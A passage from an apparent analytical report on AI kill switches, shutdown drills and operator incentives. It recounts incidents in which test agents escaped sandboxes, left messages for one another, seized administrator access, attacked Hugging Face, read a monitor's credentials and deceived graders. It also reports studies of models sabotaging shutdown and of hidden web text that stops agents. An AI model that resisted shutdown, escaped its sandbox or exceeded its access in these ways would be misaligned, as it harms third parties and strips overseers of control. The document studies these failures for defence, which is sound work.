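After the drill, staff fix whatever failed and repeat that part. A drill also fails if the agent stops but a restart on Thursday afternoon leaves the bank key broken until Monday.

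Replacing the credentials may take the longest. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that companies ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". The wholesaler would learn whom to phone at the bank from a paper exercise, but would not find out that the bank's support desk closes at five.

Even a thorough drill covers only systems the wholesaler controls or can inspect. If the agent has emailed a false order to a supplier, cancelling every task at the wholesaler won't stop the supplier's delivery. *Safe AI Evaluation* acknowledges the same limit for its own shutdown controller.

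### Six ways a stop can fail

A drill that plants the same fraud every month would soon test only whether staff remember the previous month. Perez's six scenarios of failed stops provide more variety. He wrote them for lawyers and regulators, but each one suggests a test:

| Why the stop fails | Perez's scenario | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. | Plant a payment and see whether staff stop it while the bank can still cancel it. |
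| Access | An agent lets an oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child with no account. | Ask the newest clerk, alone at 7 p.m., to stop the agent. |
| Aftermath | An agent diverts power from a country's desalination plants, which stay down for days after it stops. | Switch the agent off and pay suppliers by hand for a day. |
| Resistance and missing evidence | A system gets round the safeguards on a powerful model, and proof of the danger is scarce. | Replace the model with a script that ignores every request to stop, and make the agent's status page show that all is well. |
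| Small steps | An assistant drifts away from its task, one reasonable step at a time. | Make a series of small changes, each within the limits, and note when an alarm goes off. |
| Failure to decide | A pilot continues an unstable approach when the rules require abandoning the landing. | Hold an unannounced drill at the end of the month, when stopping delays real invoices. |

The script in the fourth test only has to keep sending payment requests, whatever reply it receives. If the switch stops the script, the wholesaler knows that stopping doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A capable model might still find a way around the switch that a simple script wouldn't try.

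Drift is hard to test because testers have to invent it. There is some encouraging evidence that monitors can detect it. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. It is unclear whether it would do as well on a year of invoices.

Operators are most likely to leave out the last test. Perez reports that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, although the rules require it and the aircraft can climb away. Pilots know how to abandon an approach and practise it, so a drill that checks only whether staff can press the button would miss the problem. A drill also gives little evidence of what staff would do with a real backlog if everyone knows that the stop is an exercise and that the invoices can wait.

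### What a run of successful drills can prove

Suppose the wholesaler runs 300 drills and the switch works every time. A switch that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass 300 independent drills in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The wholesaler can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after *n* drills without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

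At one drill a month, 300 drills would take 25 years. Twelve successful drills in the first year would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The 0.8 per cent estimate is therefore a reason to test monthly, but nobody has measured that figure. It depends on an assumed rate of 0.2 faults a year, which a few years of drills can't confirm. Drills are useful mainly because staff find faults and fix them.

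Automation could produce 300 tests in a weekend, but all of them would use the same software and permissions. The results would support the 1 per cent limit for that setup, but perhaps not after the software or permissions changed. Drills with one agent reveal little about ten agents, and drills on weekday mornings don't show who would answer the phone on a Saturday night. If the wholesaler divided its 300 drills equally among Perez's six kinds of failure, 50 successes for each kind would support a limit of only about 6 per cent for that kind. A mathematical proof, like the one for the safety kernel's last gate, can cover every case in a small piece of code, but not what the staff or the bank do.

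None of the guidance, research or product material discussed here includes results from a stop drill on a working commercial agent. Companies may well run such drills and keep the results private. Neither OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room nor its replay of the July incident describes a full stop. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and their developers disclosed almost nothing about stop features.

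Kelly cites a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and the software company Saviynt in which only 5 per cent of security chiefs felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent. He attributes this to kill switches that companies have but never test. That is plausible, but the survey figures he gives don't show it, and his employer sells a kill switch.

### Tests that depend on the model's response

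Researchers have published far more about whether a model will stop when it reads an instruction to do so. Kelly and Perez both cite Palisade Research's tests of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any recorded conversation with an agent into a test of this kind by inserting a shutdown request at a chosen point. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask to check the operator's digital signature. If the request is genuine, stopping counts as a success even when the model never checked the signature, so a model that stops for anybody could score high on genuine requests. These tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether the wholesaler's bank key still works after it has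 been revoked.

Another approach is to stop other people's agents with text they will read. *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent* (Lee and Park, 2025) considers a website owner who can't reach a malicious agent's model, harness or credentials but can control what it reads. Its method, AutoGuard, uses AI models to write and refine text, hidden from human visitors, that leads the agent to abandon its task. The paper's first version, posted in November 2025, reported success rates above 80 per cent on several models, on three kinds of task: collecting personal data, posting divisive comments and looking for security holes.

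A later version expanded the test into a benchmark, KILLBENCH, with 550 malicious requests, 250 of them adapted from an earlier benchmark. The requests cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment and misinformation, and use ten known ways of disguising a harmful request. An agent counts as stopped if it gives up for good when it reads AutoGuard's text or at the next step. The table shows how often the text stopped each model, excluding requests the model refused on its own.

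| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent that also sees images of the page | Agent told to ignore stop messages on pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 74% | 98% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6 | 48% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 | 22% | 26% | 1% |

AutoGuard's average stop rate was 47 per cent, including results from a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. The rate was 46 per cent for a manually written message posing as a system instruction, 23 per cent for a legal notice, and 4 per cent for a string of characters optimised by computer to cause refusals. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark, so small differences mean little. The benchmark also assumes that the agent reads the text, and it counts stops without measuring whether they prevented harm.

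The right-hand column shows the main weakness. The text is outside the agent, on a website the attacker doesn't control, but it works only if the model reads it and stops in response. An attacker who expects such text can prevent most of the stops by adding one instruction to the agent.

The text also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of 250 harmless tasks on ordinary pages but 22 per cent on pages with AutoGuard's text. It completed less than 2 per cent with either the handwritten message or the legal notice. Lee and Park suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment or account settings.

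A stop that works about half the time may still be worth having for a website owner with no other control over a visiting agent. The wholesaler doesn't need to rely on one, because it controls its own agent's harness and most of its keys. But a supplier could put such text on the web page where customers collect their invoices. The wholesaler's invoice agent might then stop halfway through a batch, and staff would need to work out that the supplier's website had stopped it, not their own kill switch.

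## What has stopped agents in real incidents?

Without published results from stop drills, the best evidence of how agents get stopped comes from real incidents. The best documented one began in OpenAI's test environment in 2026 and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks beforehand. Hugging Face ended the intrusion a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

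### Signs in May and June

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security holes. OpenAI ran the tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure everything the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI.

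According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on that server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. The report mentions no attempt to stop the agents at that point.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. The report does not give their reasons.

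The alarm worked, and the people who responded to it roughly understood what was happening. The agents kept running for another week because of a decision that a faster monitor would not have changed.

### A stop and an early restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package server. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, discovered that someone had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This stopped the agents, but only briefly. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

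OpenAI had closed the hole it knew about without finding out everything the agents had been doing. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about it or understand its significance. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, that staff had deleted the messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the board and the internet route were both available, and wiping a server doesn't remove what a model has learned from using it. The model's agents soon found a new way to leave notes.

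The wholesaler's requirement that staff find the cause before restarting would have been hard to meet in two days. But with that requirement, the people deciding whether to resume might at least have learned of the 27 June finding.

### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

According to the METR and Redwood Research investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart soon exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks. They first extracted data from one of its production servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and first ran a command on a production server at 16:07. By about midnight they had administrator-level access to part of its internal infrastructure.

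Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them in time (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually linked the signals and flagged the break-in, and the security team cut the agents' network access. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, almost 58 hours after the agents first extracted data, according to its technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

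Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, including earlier ones on other companies' systems. Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday and about 5,000 over the next two days. Cutting the network at the end of Saturday would have prevented those 5,000, which included most of the copying of source code, but the agents had already gained administrator access by then.

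According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company then closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

All of this happened on Hugging Face's own systems. The company didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used, so it could take away their access but could not end their runs. At OpenAI, agents kept working for another six days.

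Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, which it ran on its own machines. Operators that expect to need AI help during an emergency should probably test it in their drills.

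### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this to 17 July, while Willison puts it a day earlier. Neither company yet suspected OpenAI's agents.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents took full control of one of the machines the server ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tampered with the sensors, but an agent that can read a monitor's credentials may be able to tamper with it.

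On the same day, agents running a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left, and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Ending a run doesn't remove what it left in shared storage, so a later agent can continue from where an earlier one stopped.

The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI thus learned its agents were behind the attack while trying to help with what looked like a separate problem.

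Completing the shutdown took ten days. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 areas of the server the agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use related to the model. But on 29 July it shut down another version from that family, which staff had missed because it handled little traffic. An accurate list of what was running would have helped as much as a faster kill switch.

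OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. With so few cases, the timing could easily be a coincidence, but long tests do keep running while most staff are at home.

Much of this history comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review leaves out the warnings of May and June, the first stop and the slow response on 19 July. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable, and the company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

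### Would OpenAI's newer monitors have prevented it?

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't cover ExploitGym because the company had deployed them mainly to monitor its employees' use of coding agents. The research environment had ordinary security tools, which look for signs such as scanning and unusual logins. It lacked the reviewer that OpenAI offers its coding customers, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they run. Preliminary experiments after the incident indicated that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

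In the replay mentioned earlier, OpenAI's current monitors gave more than a day's warning of the breach. That is plausible because the models wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the automated graders, and their attempts to tamper with their own records didn't affect the logs that monitors read. With that much warning, staff would have stopped the runs more than 18 hours before the breach, even if they had taken as long to act as they did on 19 July.

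However, the test was retrospective, and it doesn't show how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged that week, which would affect how seriously staff took the page. A page is also only useful if someone acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to address this, but the replay didn't test it. A more informative test would replay the whole period from May and record each alert and what staff would have done about it.

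Some security specialists were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to detect such breakouts as they happened. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of the security company Horizon3.ai says his team saw similar breakouts in 2019. During one test on a home network, a misconfigured firewall let the agent out, and it started scanning other systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

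The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced models. In late July it put seven models through a total of 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had also deliberately given the agents open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the test's scope, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

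In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, isolated the machines and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

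That is much faster than OpenAI managed on 19 July, though AISI faced a smaller and simpler operation. AISI was also a bit lucky. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had permission to use the internet. An agent using only its ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

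By the time AISI stopped the runs, other people had prevented the worst of the harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected a file opened it in an isolated environment. According to Risky Bulletin, the model also abandoned an attack on PyPI, a public library of Python software, but then carried on with other things. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

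Stopping the runs didn't remove what the agents had put online either. One agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what was left.

### How long the stops took

Anthropic found its own cases much later. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic missed the earliest breach for about three months, so the test had presumably finished long before anyone knew there was a breach to stop.

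Each delay in the table runs from the first act listed to the first effective stop. The OpenAI case has three rows because different people stopped different parts of it.

| Incident | First act | Detection | Stop | Who stopped it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over the package server | 26 June | 27 June, but the run continued | 5 July, server taken offline | OpenAI | 9 days |
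| The agents reach the internet after the restart | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | From 19 July, 17:37, runs ended | OpenAI | 11 days 17 hours |
| The agents enter Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | By 13 July | 13 July, network access cut | Hugging Face | About 58 hours |
| AISI's test agents act outside their task | 25 July | 28 July, morning | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | AISI | About 3 days |
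| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | About 3 months later | None known | Nobody, as far as is known | Not applicable |

Most of the longest delay came from slow detection. After the restart, OpenAI's agents were at large for about 276 hours before the alert of 19 July, and for another five and a half hours before the first runs stopped. Stopping the runs as soon as the alert came would have shortened the delay by 2 per cent. In the incident in the row above, by contrast, OpenAI had an alert within about a day but did not act on it for more than a week.

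All of these cases were tests. OpenAI and AISI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so their agents were probably more likely to misbehave than the same models would be in a product. OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. No customer was relying on these agents, so the testers lost time and results by stopping them, but no sales. The delays therefore happened without the pressure a business faces when it switches off an agent that earns money.

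### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

The broadest evidence on commercial systems comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses. He used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately classified the other 1,400 using the same written rules.

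The models labeled each incident by whether the AI was central to the harm, what had stopped it, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, and he himself decided the contested cases that involved autonomous systems or physical harm. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

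| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016, after it began posting racist messages. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. In both cases the company decided to stop. Built-in cutoffs, which are closest to what most people mean by a kill switch, were the least common way systems were halted.

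The 80 per cent figure depends on what Perez counts as a stop. He doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so he excludes a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension, which also came after the accident. Stopping a fleet can prevent another accident, so there is a case for counting both.

### When a stop was missing and when nobody used it

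Perez coded none of the 972 unstopped incidents as impossible to stop. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but didn't exist. In 506 of those, this was because nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require one, and in the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology first.

This varies with how independently the system acted. The next table combines Perez's percentages and totals. "Assistive" systems help a person decide, and "agentic" ones pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

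| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez emphasises the last two columns. Non-agentic systems without a stop usually lacked anyone with the authority to halt them, while agentic ones usually lacked the technology. That supports his view that builders of agents need to provide more places to stop them.

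The column for unused stops is more relevant to whether people will use an existing kill switch. Of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, 47 (57 per cent) had a stop available, compared with 26 per cent of unstopped incidents involving non-agentic systems. If the coding is right, better switches would have helped in fewer than half of the unstopped agentic incidents, and in the rest somebody needed to use the stop that was already available.

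Agentic systems were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. He found only two systems that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic unprompted despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

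### How far to trust the figures

The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this with the formula

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected from chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.32 for feasibility, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 41 per cent of the time. Agreement of 60 per cent is a modest improvement on that. Perez notes that kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do for the question of what stopped the system.

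Both models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, he changed the classification of five. He had picked hard cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower. The classification by autonomy was among the least reliable, and it is hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one, so the 57 per cent figure is only approximate.

The split between authority and technology depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms. He counted them as cases of missing legal authority, although he accepts that platforms can't reliably screen such material in advance. Attributing them to the lack of screening technology instead would move many cases into the technology category.

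A bigger problem is that the catalogue relies on public reports. If an operator stops an agent before it does any damage, there may be nothing to report. If stopped incidents were a quarter as likely as unstopped ones to enter the catalogue, the 241 recorded stops would represent 964 actual stops, and the true share of incidents that someone stopped would be about 50 per cent instead of 20. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the 80 per cent figure for unstopped incidents describes the catalogue better than it describes AI systems in general. Perez's checks suggest that deciding the disputed cases differently would raise that figure to about 86 per cent, but they can't correct for incidents that nobody reported.

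Perez's catalogue offers little evidence yet about how businesses stop agents that send payments or run code. Few of his agentic systems resemble the wholesaler's invoice agent. His category includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm. Only six of the 30 incidents that lacked the technology for a stop involved software agents. The data also end before the incidents of July 2026.

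## Why would an operator delay or disable its own kill switch?

Perez judged that a stop had been available in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped. The catalogue rarely records why nobody used it. People may not have noticed the harm, or may not have known they could end it. An operator can also leave an agent running because stopping it would cost more than the operator expects to lose by carrying on.

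### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a software company runs invoice agents for 500 wholesalers, each paying $400 a working day. One morning it receives a warning that an attacker may have taken control of the agents. Stopping them for the day would cost the company $200,000 in fees. If the warning is right and the agents keep running, they will send the attacker $10 million over the next ten hours.

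Call the cost of the stop *S*, the harm it would prevent *H*, and the probability that the warning is right *p*. If the company carries on, the expected harm is *pH*. If it stops, it loses *S* whether or not the warning was right. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *S*, or

*p* > *S*/*H*.

Here the threshold is $200,000 / $10 million, or 2 per cent. (The earlier rule for alarms counted the cost of a stop only when the alarm was false. When *S* is small compared with *H*, the two rules give nearly the same answer.)

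However, most of the stolen money would belong to the wholesalers, and the company's contracts may limit what it owes them. If the company bears only a share *b* of the harm, its own threshold is *S*/(*bH*). If it bears a tenth of the harm, that threshold is $200,000 / $1 million, or 20 per cent.

If the warning has between a 2 and 20 per cent chance of being right, the company saves money by carrying on when it should stop. At 10 per cent, carrying on causes an expected loss of $1 million, of which the company bears $100,000, while stopping would cost it $200,000.

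### Dependent customers and a rival that keeps running

The cost of a stop tends to grow as customers come to rely on the agent. In the agent's first month, the wholesalers still have clerks who can pay the bills by hand. A year later, the clerks may have other jobs, and the wholesalers may have negotiated compensation for each day the agent is down. Compensation of $600 per wholesaler would add $300,000 to the cost of a one-day stop.

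Many businesses expect to become this dependent soon. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 73 per cent of the organisations it surveyed expected agents to become vital within a year. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, already spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are the most exposed, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

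A stop costs the company even more if a rival keeps running, because customers can switch to it. Each wholesaler pays the company about $100,000 a year in fees. If five of the 500 switch after the stop, the company loses another $500,000 in fees over a year.

| What the stop costs the company | *S* | Threshold if it bears all the harm | Threshold if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's fees | $200,000 | 2% | 20% |
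| Fees and compensation | $500,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Fees, compensation and five lost customers | $1 million | 10% | 100% |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the company gains nothing by stopping, even if it is certain that an attacker controls the agents. Losing only 1 per cent of its customers is enough to produce this result. If the rival had to stop on the same evidence, most of that last $500,000 would disappear.

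### Why waiting can look cheaper

An operator that intends to stop its agent may still delay doing so. Suppose the company would lose only a day's fees by stopping, and its staff think the warning is 30 per cent likely to be right, which is above the company's own threshold for stopping. They could stop now or first investigate for an hour, which would expose a false alarm half the time and never dismiss a real one.

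Waiting saves the $200,000 if the alarm is false and the investigation reveals it. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so waiting saves $70,000 on average. If the alarm is real, another $1 million is lost during the hour, which adds an average loss of $300,000. The company bears only $30,000 of that, so it gains $40,000 on average by waiting, while the company and its customers together lose $230,000.

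In general, if an hour's investigation exposes a false alarm with probability *q*, and the agents do *h* of harm an hour, the company gains by waiting when (1 − *p*)*qS* is greater than *pbh*. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, because checking first is reasonable for a company that bears a tenth of the harm.

### Pressure that leaves the switch in place

An operator that wants fewer stops has little reason to remove the kill switch, which customers and auditors might notice. It can make stops rarer or shorter in quieter ways. Each leaves different evidence:

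| Form of pressure | What it might look like at the software company | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher alert thresholds | After complaints about interruptions, an alarm that went off at $50,000 of payments an hour now goes off at $500,000. | A dated history of the settings, with who asked for each change and why, and the share of planted frauds caught before and after. |
| Exempted systems | The three largest customers' agents bypass the gateway because it slows them down. | A list of running agents compared with the list of agents the check covers, with the revenue from each. |
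| Slow escalation | The engineer on call needs a sales director's agreement to stop a large customer's agent. | The times of the alarm, the first review, the decision and the stop, and the name of everyone consulted. |
| Punishment for false alarms | A clerk who paused the agents needlessly loses her bonus. | Performance reviews, confidential interviews, and a drop in stops by staff while the number of alarms stays the same. |
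| Early restart | The agents resume before staff have found the cause, because month-end invoices are due. | The time of the restart compared with the time staff met each restart condition. |

Punishing staff for needless stops makes them slower to use a kill switch because the person at the button has her own threshold for pressing it. If a clerk expects to lose £1,000 for a needless stop and the equivalent of £500 in blame for missing a fraud, she does best to press the button only when she thinks fraud is at least two-thirds likely, even if the company's policy is to stop at 2 per cent.

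All of these changes can also have innocent explanations. A company might raise an alert threshold because its staff were getting more false alarms than they could handle, and OpenAI's early restart in July 2026 seems to have happened because the company didn't know what its agents had been doing. A single record is therefore rarely enough to tell whether money was the reason.

An auditor would learn more by comparing many alarms. If commercial pressure matters, the company is likely to take longer to respond to equally strong alarms when stopping the agent is expensive, such as at the end of the month or when the customer is large. Busier staff could also explain delays at the end of the month, so the auditor would need to check whether routine alarms, which never lead to a stop, also take longer to handle then.

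### What operators say and do

Surveys from 2026 suggest that businesses often loosen controls on AI to move faster. The security company Trend Micro surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers and found that 67 per cent had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns (*Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up*, 2026). One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep up with competitors and internal demand.

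Delinea, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers and found that 90 per cent of organisations press their security teams to loosen identity controls for the sake of AI projects (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity*). SecurityBrief UK reported that two in three said they don't consistently enforce controls that conflict with business speed.

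There are also signs that organisations are slow to escalate problems. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 15 per cent of organisations are unsure who is responsible when an agent does something it shouldn't. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 31 per cent of security chiefs, and only 12 per cent of those in the United States, felt fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk to accept. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 47 per cent of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or days.

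These figures need some discounting. Trend Micro, Delinea and Okta all sell products that address the problems they report, and "pressure" could mean anything from a manager's impatient question to a direct order. Slow responses may come from confusion. In a survey that the security vendor Token Security paid for and helped to write, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82 per cent of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. Such agents escape every check, though nobody decided to exempt them. None of these figures measures how often operators have kept running an agent they believed was dangerous.

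Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. In auto mode, the agent works for longer without interruption, and business-plan customers who use it submit about 25 per cent more code changes. That gives a rough idea of how much interruptions reduce output, although the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

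Anthropic considers auto mode at least as safe as manual review. It says auto mode did as well or better on every measure it tested, which is plausible if people approve nearly everything by habit. Auto mode also gets more work out of Anthropic's product, so the company had a commercial reason for the change too. An outsider can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

### Knight Capital: every reason to stop

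On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to trading software that it couldn't stop for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

Knight had updated the program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the update, and that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders set off the old code, which no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

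Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders, and the screen they were watching didn't show the limit.

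Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares bought and shares sold short, at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. If all of these positions had passed through that account, a circuit breaker set at $2 million would have tripped in about a second. Knight knew how to build one, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

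Instead, staff tried to repair the program while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the same fault then appeared on those servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

The SEC doesn't describe anyone deciding to keep trading for profit, and such a decision would have made little sense. Knight was losing an average of more than $10 million of its own money a minute, so it would have recovered any cost of stopping almost at once. The trades also gave other investors worse prices, but Knight's own losses were large enough to give it a strong reason to stop.

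Commercial pressure may have played a part before the launch, since the date was fixed and nobody checked the technician's work. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system mistakenly used test data to quote prices, and it fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC treats all this as missing controls and doesn't find that Knight left them out to save money. Knight failed that morning mainly because it was unprepared, and a stronger incentive to stop would probably not have helped.

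### Uber: a car that held back its brakes

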